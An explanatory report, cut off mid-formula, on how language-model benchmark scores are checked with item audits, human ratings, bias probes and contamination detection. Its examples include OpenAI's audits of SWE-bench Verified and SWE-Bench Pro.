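# Combining human ratings, bias tests and contamination checks in the evaluation of language models

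## Why evaluators add other checks to benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure what a language model (a program that generates text) can do. Each question or task is called an item. The grader, which decides whether an answer is right, can be an answer key, test code, a person or another model. Some benchmarks cover many subjects. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from professional exams in fields from law to computer science, and GPQA, a set of science questions that non-experts answer poorly even with 30 minutes to search the internet. Others are narrower, such as BBQ, which tests for social prejudice in a model's answers. Running a benchmark takes little human labour and gives figures that people can compare across models,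 so developers usually lead with benchmark scores when they release a new model.

### From a phenomenon to a claim

A benchmark score counts the answers that a grader accepted. To draw a conclusion about the model from that count, a reader has to trust a chain of steps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, divides the chain into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. Its worked example is the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, which gives the model a point if its answer is identical to the one in the key. The claim is whatever someone concludes from the score, such as that one model reasons better than another.

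A hypothetical benchmark of the same type shows how the links can fail. It has 100 word problems, including this one: "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many are left?" The answer is 18. A model scores 80 on the benchmark.

Suppose the person who wrote the answer key got 4 items wrong, including the one about the rolls, for which they put 16. The model answered all 4 correctly and lost 4 points. On 3 other items it wrote the right number as a word ("eighteen" for "18"), and the exact-match rule marked these wrong. So it had 87 right answers. But 15 of the items had also appeared, with their solutions, on a homework website included in the training data, and the model got all 15 right. On the 85 items it had never seen, it got 72 right, or 84.7%. Its accuracy also varied by dialect. It got 76 of the 80 items in Standard American English right (95%), but only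 11 of the 20 in African American English (55%). A reader could not infer any of this from the score of 80. Some of these errors lower the score and others raise it, so there is no rule of thumb for correcting it.

Real benchmarks do break in this way. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents, meaning models that act through software tools, can reproduce scientific results. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, a results page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists a score of 42.22% for that model on the benchmark's hard version. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model with different agent software. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the leaderboard's team, reports that the new results were drastically better, especially after a few grading errors were corrected. Within days the team declared the benchmark solved. According to the leaderboard page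 *CORE-Bench Hard*, correcting those errors took manual scoring. Better grading doesn't account for the whole jump, since the software changed too, but the model's ability was well above what the 42% score suggested.

A benchmark's tasks can fail to represent the ability it is meant to measure, even if the answers are scored correctly. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam whose setters keep the arithmetic easy because contestants can't use calculators. A model's AIME score therefore would not predict how well it solves the same problems with large numbers, which language models struggle with.

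### The added checks

Evaluators have five main ways to look behind a score.

- In an item audit, people go through the questions, the answer key and the grading code and look for mistakes. An audit would turn up the 16 in the baker's problem.
- In a contamination check, evaluators look for benchmark items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Where they have no access to the data, they look for signs of it in the model's behaviour.
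- Human ratings are people's recorded judgements of a model's outputs, as a score, a label or a choice between two outputs. Evaluators need them most for summaries, advice and other open-ended writing, where no key can list every good answer.
- A bias probe is a test built to bring out one kind of bias. Usually the evaluator changes a single feature of the input, such as a name or a dialect, and compares the answers.
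- Reading outputs means what it sounds like. For agents, the reader goes through the transcript, which is the full record of a run: instructions, reasoning shown, tool calls, output and grading. This is how somebody notices that a model wrote "eighteen" and got no point.

"Bias" has two meanings here, and each needs different checks. Evaluators check the tested model for social bias, which is a difference in how a model describes or treats people depending on the group they belong to. They check model judges, the language models they use to grade other models' outputs, for judge bias, which is a systematic error in grading. In *FreeEval*, a paper on an evaluation toolkit, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) mention two well-documented forms of judge bias: favouring an answer because of its position and favouring it because of its length. Correcting a judge's preference for long answers does not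 show whether the tested model treats women and men alike. A bias can be of both kinds, though, as when a judge gives lower marks to good answers in African American English.

In measurement theory, reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* items correctly, and the items are a random sample of the possible questions, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 80% on 100 items, that is 4 percentage points, so the same model could easily have scored 75% or 85% on another 100 questions of the same kind. With 1,000 items, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points. Prompt wording and the choice of human raters add variation that this formula leaves out.

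Validity is how far a score supports a claim based on it. A score can be perfectly reliable and still have no validity. For example, a model that has memorised all 100 word problems in a test will score 100 on every run, and more runs will not reveal that it cannot reason. Validity is also much harder to establish than reliability. CSET wrote in its explainer that researchers did not yet have solid methods for judging how well evaluations predict real-world outcomes.

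### GPT-3: three analyses beside the scores

All three checks were in use by 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Alongside GPT-3's scores on dozens of benchmarks, the paper reported a contamination analysis, an experiment with human readers and a set of bias tests.

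The team analyzed contamination because a bug had made their filter for benchmark text fail on long documents such as books. The filter was meant to search the training data for any run of 13 words shared with a benchmark and remove it, along with 200 characters on either side. If this split a document into more than ten pieces, the filter discarded the document. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so the team measured how the remaining overlap affected scores. They called a benchmark item "dirty" if it shared a run of words (8 to 13 for most benchmarks) with any training document and "clean" if it did not, and they compared the score on clean items with the score on all items.

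The team flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet excluding flagged items hardly changed most scores. They withheld results for four benchmarks drawn from Wikipedia and for the Children's Book Test, because almost all of that material was in the training data. They marked two other results with an asterisk. For the Winograd test, they had found 132 of the problems in the training data in a different format. For PIQA, a test of common-sense physics, they flagged 29% of the items, and accuracy was 82.3% on all items but 79.3% on the clean ones. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the team suspected that the flagged items were simply easier, though they could not prove it.

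Comparing a model's score on all items with its score on the clean ones can mislead, because the clean items may be of a different kind. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Brown and colleagues flagged 94% of the items as possibly contaminated, and the score fell from 36.5 on all items to 29.5 on the clean ones. But the matching documents contained only the passages, not the questions and answers, and the model gets the passage during the test anyway. The lower score more likely arose because the few clean items differed from the rest. If the clean items are easier, they could also hide a real effect of memorisation. Brown and colleagues thought this unlikely, since so many of the shifts in score were close to zero.

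"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports an experiment that recruited about 80 people in the United States for each model tested. Participants read 25 short news articles, about half written by people and half by the model, and judged who or what had written each one. They were right 52% of the time with GPT-3's articles (95% confidence interval 49% to 54%), where guessing gives 50%, and 86% of the time with articles from a deliberately bad model used as a control. Without the control, the 52% might only mean that the participants were not trying. Results were nearly the same for articles of about 500 words, at 52% for GPT-3 and 88% for the control. The experiment measured whether the writing could pass as human, not whether the articles were true, and GPT-3 had no access to the facts behind the headlines it was given.

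The bias probes covered gender, race and religion. For gender, the team gave GPT-3 the opening "The [occupation] was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of a male and a female word coming next. The male word was likelier for 83% of them. They summed this up as the average, over all occupations, of

log( P(female word | opening) / P(male word | opening) ),

which is zero if the two are equally likely and negative if occupations lean male. The average was −1.11. With "The competent [occupation] was a" it was −2.14, and with "incompetent" −1.15. If the logarithm is the natural one, male words were typically about 3 times as likely as female words in the neutral version and about 8.5 times as likely in the "competent" version.

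For race, the team generated 800 texts for each prompt and rated whether the words that occurred unusually often with each group were positive or negative. "Asian" had the most positive words in three of the seven model sizes, and "Black" had the most negative words in five. For religion, "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. The team called all these results preliminary. Their prompts mentioned race explicitly, and a word count cannot distinguish a text that is hostile to Black people from one about the history of slavery, because both contain many negative words.

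### HELM: several metrics on the same material

The GPT-3 probes used their own prompts, so they could not show whether the model also answered ordinary benchmark questions less well for some groups than for others. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this with HELM, the suite they introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. HELM has 16 core scenarios, each a task in a particular domain, such as answering questions or summarising news. For each scenario, they measured as many of seven kinds of metric as they could.

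| Metric | What HELM measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The standard score for the scenario, averaged over items |
| Calibration | The gap between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are right |
| Robustness | Worst-case accuracy after small changes such as typos |
| Fairness | Accuracy after a change of dialect, or of the race or gender of people in the text; accuracy by group where the data allow |
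| Bias | Uneven rates at which generated text mentions groups or links them to stereotyped terms |
| Toxicity | The share of generated texts that an automatic detector labels toxic |
| Efficiency | Energy, carbon emissions and time |

Fairness and bias are separate rows because fairness concerns accuracy on a task, while bias concerns the content of generated text. The metric for bias in gender representation measures how far the shares of male and female terms are from an even split. If a model's texts contain 5 male terms and 2 female terms, the shares are 5/7 and 2/7, each 0.214 away from an even split, so the bias is 0.214.

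Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric. Most of the missing pairs make no sense, such as measuring toxicity when a model only picks from given options and generates no text. They left out others because they doubted that the measurement would be valid. They ran 30 models under the same conditions, which raised the share of core scenarios on which the average model had results from 17.9% to 96.0%.

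Those models are long out of date, but the results still show what a single average can conceal. One scenario asked models to recognise toxic comments. A model from Anthropic was right 61.0% of the time overall, 62.8% on comments that mentioned Christians and 54.7% on comments that mentioned Muslims. OPT, a model from Meta, seemed even-handed on race, with 51.3% on comments mentioning Black people and 50.8% on comments mentioning White people. Once the evaluators added small changes such as typos, the figures fell to 8.8% and 24.3%. An evaluator who had split the scores by group and stopped there would have seen no difference. (At around 50% on a yes-or-no question, OPT was no better than guessing, so nobody should have used it for this job in any case.)

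HELM also showed how much a score can depend on the prompt's format. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, OPT scored 79.1% when each answer option was in a separate prompt, but 30.2% when a single prompt listed all the options after five worked examples.

### Who checks the checks

Liang and colleagues acknowledged several limits of HELM. They did not know how much of its test data the 30 models had already seen, they used a toxicity detector with known flaws, and they wrote that the validity of their social bias measures "has largely not been verified". Contamination was a practical concern because the test sets are public and anybody can train on them. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" models deliberately trained on the test sets of all ten scenarios in HELM-lite, a smaller version of the suite.

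Each added check is itself a measurement, with its own chain from phenomenon to claim. Counting overlapping words is supposed to reveal memorised answers, but on DROP it mostly found harmless overlap with background passages. A model used as a judge may pick the longer answer instead of the better one. Yu and colleagues call the testing of evaluation methods meta-evaluation, and they regard human judgement as the gold standard for it. Yet when people tried to identify machine-written news articles, they easily spotted those from a bad model but did barely better than chance on GPT-3's. Evaluators who use people to correct the other checks therefore also need evidence about how well those people judge.

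## Auditing the questions, the answer key and the grading code

The item audit comes first because the other checks mostly rely on the grader's verdicts. A full audit has six steps.

1. Run the reference answers, which the benchmark's makers supply as correct, through the grader.
2. Collect the items that strong models keep failing.
3. Have several experts review each of these items independently.
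4. Settle their disagreements with a further review.
5. Classify the faults.
6. Repair or remove the faulty items and score the models again.

### Running the reference answers through the grader

Running the reference answers through the grader takes minutes and needs no experts. If the grader works, they should score 100%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, using the LM Evaluation Harness, a program for running benchmarks maintained by the research group EleutherAI. The reference solutions for MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, scored about 70%.

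MATH solutions mark the final answer with a formatting command that draws a box around it. The error occurred because the harness removed this command before passing the answer to a parser that needed the box to find it. The parser read a boxed 9/7 correctly but returned nothing for a bare 9/7, so the model got no point whatever it had written. A model that solved every problem would therefore also have scored about 70%. The developers fixed the bug by passing the whole solution to the parser. Versions before 0.4.8 (August 2025) have the fault, so older MATH scores from the harness's "Math Verify" metric may be too low.

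A grader that accepts every answer would also give the reference answers 100%, so evaluators should test it on wrong answers as well. For example, Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that each test in ProgramBench, a Meta benchmark in which an agent rebuilds a program it can run but not read, must pass on the original program and fail on a dummy.

Even then, some faults get through. In the baker's problem, the grader would give full marks to the mistaken reference answer of 16. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors like this, which the reference answer and the grader share, in benchmarks where a model must apply written rules to a case.

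Models also write answers in forms that the reference answers don't take. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a grader that searched a small model's free-form answers for a recognisable choice. It found one in only 44% and marked the other 56% wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PHYBench, a physics benchmark, in which the reference answer for the tension in a rope was √6*P*/18. A model wrote the equivalent *P*/(3√6), and the grader gave it zero. To catch these failures, an evaluator has to run real model outputs through the grader, count how many it cannot parse, and check a few dozen of the answers it rejected.

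### Choosing which items to review

MMLU alone has about 14,000 questions, so experts can't read everything. The simplest shortcut is to review what one strong model keeps getting wrong. With results from many models, an evaluator can do better, because on a sound item the stronger models should succeed more often than the weaker ones. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, test this with several statistics. One is the correlation between the models' results on an item, *x* (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and their total scores, *S*:

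*r* = Cov(*x*, *S*) / (σ<sub>*x*</sub> σ<sub>*S*</sub>).

Suppose five models score 40, 55, 70, 80 and 90 on the benchmark with the baker's problem. The two weakest make a multiplication error and answer 16, which the faulty key accepts. The other three answer 18. The results on this item are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and their correlation with the benchmark scores is −0.90. A negative correlation is a good reason to check the item, but it doesn't prove that the key is wrong, since the item may test a skill that strong models lack. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the items that Truong and colleagues flagged. None of the statistics found all the known faults in GSM8K.

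Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fit a curve to each item using results from 114 models. The probability that a model of ability θ gives the answer in the key is

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, and *c* is the success rate of very weak models. The ceiling *d* is the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model. Land and Bikel fit each item once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, and flag it if the second curve fits better, which means that models move away from the key as they get stronger. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, against 3% of the others. A language model gave these verdicts after comparing the opinions of several others, so the figures are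 weaker evidence than expert review.

### Types of fault

The clearest examples come from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, and its successors. Each SWE-bench item starts from an issue, usually a bug report, in an open-source software project. The project's developers fixed the issue by changing the code and added tests for their fix. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change, or patch. To be graded correct, the patch must pass the developers' tests, which the model never sees, and older tests that check that nothing else broke. Many faults arise because the developers wrote their tests to check their own fix, but the benchmark uses them to judge every possible fix.

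OpenAI sorts the faults into four types.

- Overly strict tests demand details of the developers' own solution. In an item from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a working patch that calls the function something else fails.
- Underspecified prompts leave out things that the tests require. An item from the mathematics library SymPy comes from a change that fixed three bugs. The prompt describes one of them, and the tests check all three.
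- Low-coverage tests check too little. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an item from NodeBB, a program for running web forums. Users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an address. A patch that still demands one can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the model to the wrong behaviour. In an item that The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces to the OpenLibrary project, the prompt asks for one space before a vertical bar, and the hidden tests expect two. A model that follows the instructions fails.

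The boundaries are not sharp. Adding the function's name to the prompt would repair the pylint item, so a reviewer could fairly call that prompt underspecified. Sometimes the tests are wrong. In an item from the project flipt, described in the LessWrong post, the developers had accidentally made an "is not one of" check behave like "is one of". They later fixed the bug, but the benchmark kept the old tests, so a correct patch fails them.

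The answer key is a common source of errors in question-and-answer benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit of Arabic benchmarks in which at least two of three judges identified the key as the problem for about half of the removed items. It also cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by auditing SWE-bench. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 items and kept 500. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, put the remaining error rate at 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

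By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI selected the 138 items that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each item, and another team checked every fault they reported. Of these items, 59.4% had material faults: overly strict tests in 35.5%, tests for behaviour that the prompt didn't mention in 18.8%, and other problems in 5.1%.

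Those percentages correspond to about 49, 26 and 7 items, or 82 altogether, which is 16.4% of the 500 items in the full benchmark. The 59.4% figure can't be applied to all 500, because OpenAI picked the 138 for being hard to pass, and unfair tests are one reason an item is hard to pass. If 59.4% of the benchmark were nearly impossible, models could hardly score above 41%, but the best one scored 80.9%. The 16.4% is better read as a minimum, since the engineers did not review the other 362 items.

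If those 82 items really were impossible, a perfect engineer would score 83.6%, and the best model was less than three points below that. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost unsolvable, which led it to suspect contamination.

### The memory probe

OpenAI then built an automated contamination detector to estimate whether a model had seen an item in training. For each item in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave its model GPT-5 the reference patch, the tests and the description. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get a target model to output what it had memorized, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the target model produced. If the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in its questions. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

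The probe targeted GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. From a short snippet of one task description, GPT-5.2 produced the key lines of the reference patch. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the file, the function and the four lines that another patch removed, and quoted the developers' comment above them word for word. Given only an item's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the task text and the patch. OpenAI concluded that all three had been trained on at least some of the items. It didn't report how many items were affected, so the probe establishes exposure but not how widespread it was.

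Exposure is particularly useful on underspecified items. In one item from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the prompt does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter was added around Django 4.1. A better programmer who had never read Django's release notes would have had to guess the name. Passing such an item is better evidence of what was in the training data than of coding skill. Removing faulty items would therefore also reduce the advantage of contaminated models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

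### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, presented their benchmark as substantially harder and closer to the work of software companies. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

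This time, an automated filter read the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts for the whole set and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then ran two reviews of the flagged tasks in parallel. In one, AI agents examined the code, ran tests and looked at why models had failed. They repeated this several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task. They judged it from the prompt, the tests and the reference patch before seeing the filter's analysis, which should have made them less likely to simply agree with it.

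| | Tasks | Share of the 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 286 | 39.1% |
| Broken, according to the agents and researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Broken, according to the engineers | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and wrote that "we retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro". It did not name a replacement.

The reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). Low-coverage tests would be hard to spot because they produce only passes, without the puzzling failures that a strict test causes.

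### Faults in items that models pass

An audit that starts from failures will miss most of the lenient tests, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had no category for them. Lenient tests raise scores, whereas strict tests lower them. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) started from passes instead. It took 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, produced by 30 leading agents, and retested them with stronger tests written by a language model. Some of the new tests covered relevant lines of code that the old tests never ran. For the others, the model first wrote patches that looked right and passed the existing tests but were wrong, then wrote tests to reject them.

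The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. The top agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. In one Django item, the code had to convert a password to text before using it. The old test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 wrong patches had passed. The team used language models to decide which patches counted as wrong, and some of the new tests may be too strict. The team tried to prevent this by loosening any test that depended on details of the reference patch.

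People can also judge patches that pass the tests, but their verdicts need a baseline. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares the grader's verdicts with those of maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference patches, all of which had gone into the real projects. METR therefore reports scores as a percentage of that baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 points below the grader's. Bad tests account for only part of that gap, since a maintainer can reject a working patch for its style.

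Other faults don't show up in any model's score. If every model gives the same wrong answer and the key agrees with it, the item looks easy. *Jais 3* acknowledges this gap in its own audit, and Land and Bikel had to exclude 8% of their items from curve-fitting because every text-generating model gave the same answer to each, usually the one in the key.

The remedy is to review a random sample of the passed items as well. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports such a check by Datacurve, which drew 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random. The grader had rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. However, a language model judged which solutions were correct, and Datacurve promotes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, that did far better in the same comparison.

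A random sample also gives an estimate for the whole benchmark. Suppose OpenAI had drawn 60 of the 362 unreviewed items in SWE-bench Verified and found faults in 6. That 10% rate would imply about 36 faulty items among the 362, with a standard error of about 14. Adding the 82 known faulty items would bring the total to about 118, or 23.6% of the benchmark, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

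### Repairing items and scoring again

Ansari and colleagues, a team of physicists led from Yale, audited six physics benchmarks and attributed each apparent failure to the model, the grader or the benchmark. In the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises, only 4 of the 152 cases they reviewed were the model's errors. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions in many fields, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit.

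The second figure should be read with care, because it covers 116 questions and the first covers 202. The team looked for faults only among questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs. If the model had scored zero on all 86 missing questions, dropping them would alone have raised its score to 82%. Experts had good reason to remove faulty questions, but faulty questions that the model passed by luck stayed in. Selecting on one model's failures can also favour that model over others, which may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points to 3.0. It would be fairer to choose the questions to check from the failures of all the models under comparison.

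Their results on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, separate the two sources of error better. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score was 32.3% on 70 problems. When the team regraded it on 56 of them using their own reference solutions, it scored 82.6% with the questions unchanged. Repairing the questions and dropping two raised the score to 87.5%. Most of the gap therefore came from the grading, although the 14 problems they left out may have been harder.

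Re-scoring can also change the order of models. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards.

Repaired test items also need review, especially if a model rewrote them. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models rewrote faulty items from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of items with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automated checker found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the rewritten items.

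Other people can repeat the scoring only if the auditors publish a verdict for each item. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings on both coding benchmarks without the labels for individual tasks. A company with a SWE-Bench Pro score for its own model therefore can't work out what the score would be without the broken tasks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and, where part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, a second score on that part.

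## Keeping test questions out of training data and finding them there

An audited test question is useful only while models have not trained on it, which is hard to guarantee once the question is on the web. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets. A developer who excludes the original file may therefore still train on a copy.

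### Preventing exposure

Benchmark makers can keep their items private, but according to Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, outsiders then can't audit them. If the baker's problem were private, nobody outside could notice that its answer key gives 16 instead of 18. Anyone who uses private items to test a company's model over the internet also sends the company every question and has to trust it not to train on them. Makers can instead publish the items in encrypted form, a proposal that Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) mention in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. Web crawlers can't read an encrypted file, but a person can still decrypt it and post the questions.

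Another approach is to use only items written after the model's training data ends. LiveBench, for example, draws its questions from recent sources. The evaluator has to know the cutoff date, though, and developers don't always publish one. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) had no public cutoff for two recent models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so they could not rule out that these models had seen some of the test texts from 2026. New items can also repeat old ones, as when an exam written this year reuses a problem that has been on homework websites for a decade. The protection is also temporary, since items written in March are no longer safe for a model whose training data runs to June.

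Replacing the questions regularly renews the protection, but it takes constant work and makes scores harder to compare over time. If this year's questions are easier, this year's models will look better than they are. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest combining new, unpublished items with a stable set of anchor items that appears in every edition. The anchors help evaluators tell whether a change in score comes from the models or from the questions. Because the anchors stay in use longest, they are also the items most likely to leak.

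A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's makers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the code and discard any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks released in 2022, has one. Adding the string takes almost no effort, but it only works if developers filter for it, and a copy of the questions without the code will pass the filter. Evaluators can also ask a model to complete the code. A model that succeeds has almost certainly trained on a document containing it, though that document may not have included any of the questions.

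### Searching the training corpus

Someone with access to the training data can search it for the test items directly. The simplest method is to look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. Suppose a homework website has this version of the baker's problem: "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20 rolls. How many are left?" The benchmark item is the same except that it has 30 in place of 20. Every run of 13 words in the 17-word item includes the 30, so a search for shared 13-word runs finds no match. Of the item's 13 runs of five words, 8 avoid the 30 and also occur on the website, an overlap of 62%. Searching for shorter runs catches more altered copies but also produces more accidental matches on stock phrases.

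Weighting reduces the accidental matches. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, a report on a small language model from the carmaker Xpeng, weighted five-word runs by inverse document frequency. This is usually the logarithm of the number of documents divided by the number that contain the run, so a rare run counts for more than "how many are there in". They then combined the overlap of the questions with that of the answers:

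score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap.

They examined pairs that scored above 0.3, and counted an item as contaminated if the score reached 0.8 or the answer overlap reached 0.5. They settled borderline cases with rules for each benchmark and by hand. If all runs had equal weight, the website's version of the baker's problem would score 0.75 × 0.62 = 0.46, because its answer is 28 instead of 18. They would examine it but not automatically count it as contaminated.

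To find paraphrases, Yang and colleagues compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They retrieved pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means that the two lists point in the same direction), had a language model check them, and then had people check them again. A pair counted only if both questions asked for the same thing. However, they ran this search on the fine-tuning data, the much smaller set of example conversations used late in training. A paraphrase among the 6.2 trillion tokens of pretraining text could have escaped them. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

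Soft matching lies between n-grams and embeddings. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) built a tool that matches words in order but allows words of similar meaning and missing or extra words. They flagged a question if at least 80% of its ten-token runs had a match in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. In the baker's problem, only 2 of the 8 ten-word runs avoid the changed number, so exact matching would miss the website's copy, but a tool that treats 20 as similar to 30 would find it.

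Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Soft matching added 36, and Yoneda and colleagues confirmed 29 of these by hand. Eighteen were near-copies, with changes such as an added comma, and eleven were the same problem with different numbers. One MATH problem is to find the larger of two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11. The corpus contained the same problem with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed immediately by the solution.

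The small number of additions could mean that altered copies are rare, or that the tool misses most of them. It compares texts word by word, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", and it would miss a full paraphrase or a translation. Corpus search also can't show whether the items it finds affected the model's answers, but it is the only kind of detector that gives the evaluator a passage to read.

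### How to score a detector

A detector that works from the model's behaviour gives each test item a score, and the evaluator flags every item that scores above some threshold. To measure the detector's errors, researchers run it on items they already know were or were not in the training data. The hit rate is the share of seen items it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unseen items it flags.

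Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so researchers often report the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen seen item gets a higher number than a randomly chosen unseen one. If two seen items get 3 and 5 and two unseen items get 1 and 4, the seen item is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

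How many of a detector's flags are correct depends partly on how many items the model has seen, so an evaluator cannot work it out from the error rates or the AUROC alone. If the model has seen 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, a detector with a hit rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10% would flag, on average, 35 seen items and 95 unseen ones, so about 27% of its flags would be correct.

| | Seen | Not seen | Total |
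|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 flags (27%) are correct. An evaluator who deleted every flagged item would remove 95 uncontaminated ones and keep 15 contaminated ones. If the model had seen 500 of the items, the same detector would flag 400, and 350 of those flags (87.5%) would be correct.

The flags are more useful for estimating the total share of items the model saw in training. If *f* is the share of items flagged, *h* the hit rate and *q* the false-positive rate, that share is about (*f* − *q*)/(*h* − *q*). In the example, this gives (0.13 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10) = 5%, which is correct. But if the false-positive rate on this benchmark were 13%, a completely clean benchmark would produce the same 130 flags. The estimate therefore depends on accurate values of *h* and *q*, which researchers usually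 measured on other texts.

### Detectors that need token probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If an evaluator can see these probabilities, the simplest detector is the average log-probability of the tokens in a test question, on the theory that a model gives higher probabilities to text it has trained on. But easy tokens are probable whether or not the model has seen the text. Min-K% Prob, which Shi and colleagues published in 2024, therefore uses only the least likely ones:

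Min-K%(*x*) = (1/|*M*|) Σ<sub>*i* ∈ *M*</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*i*−1</sub>),

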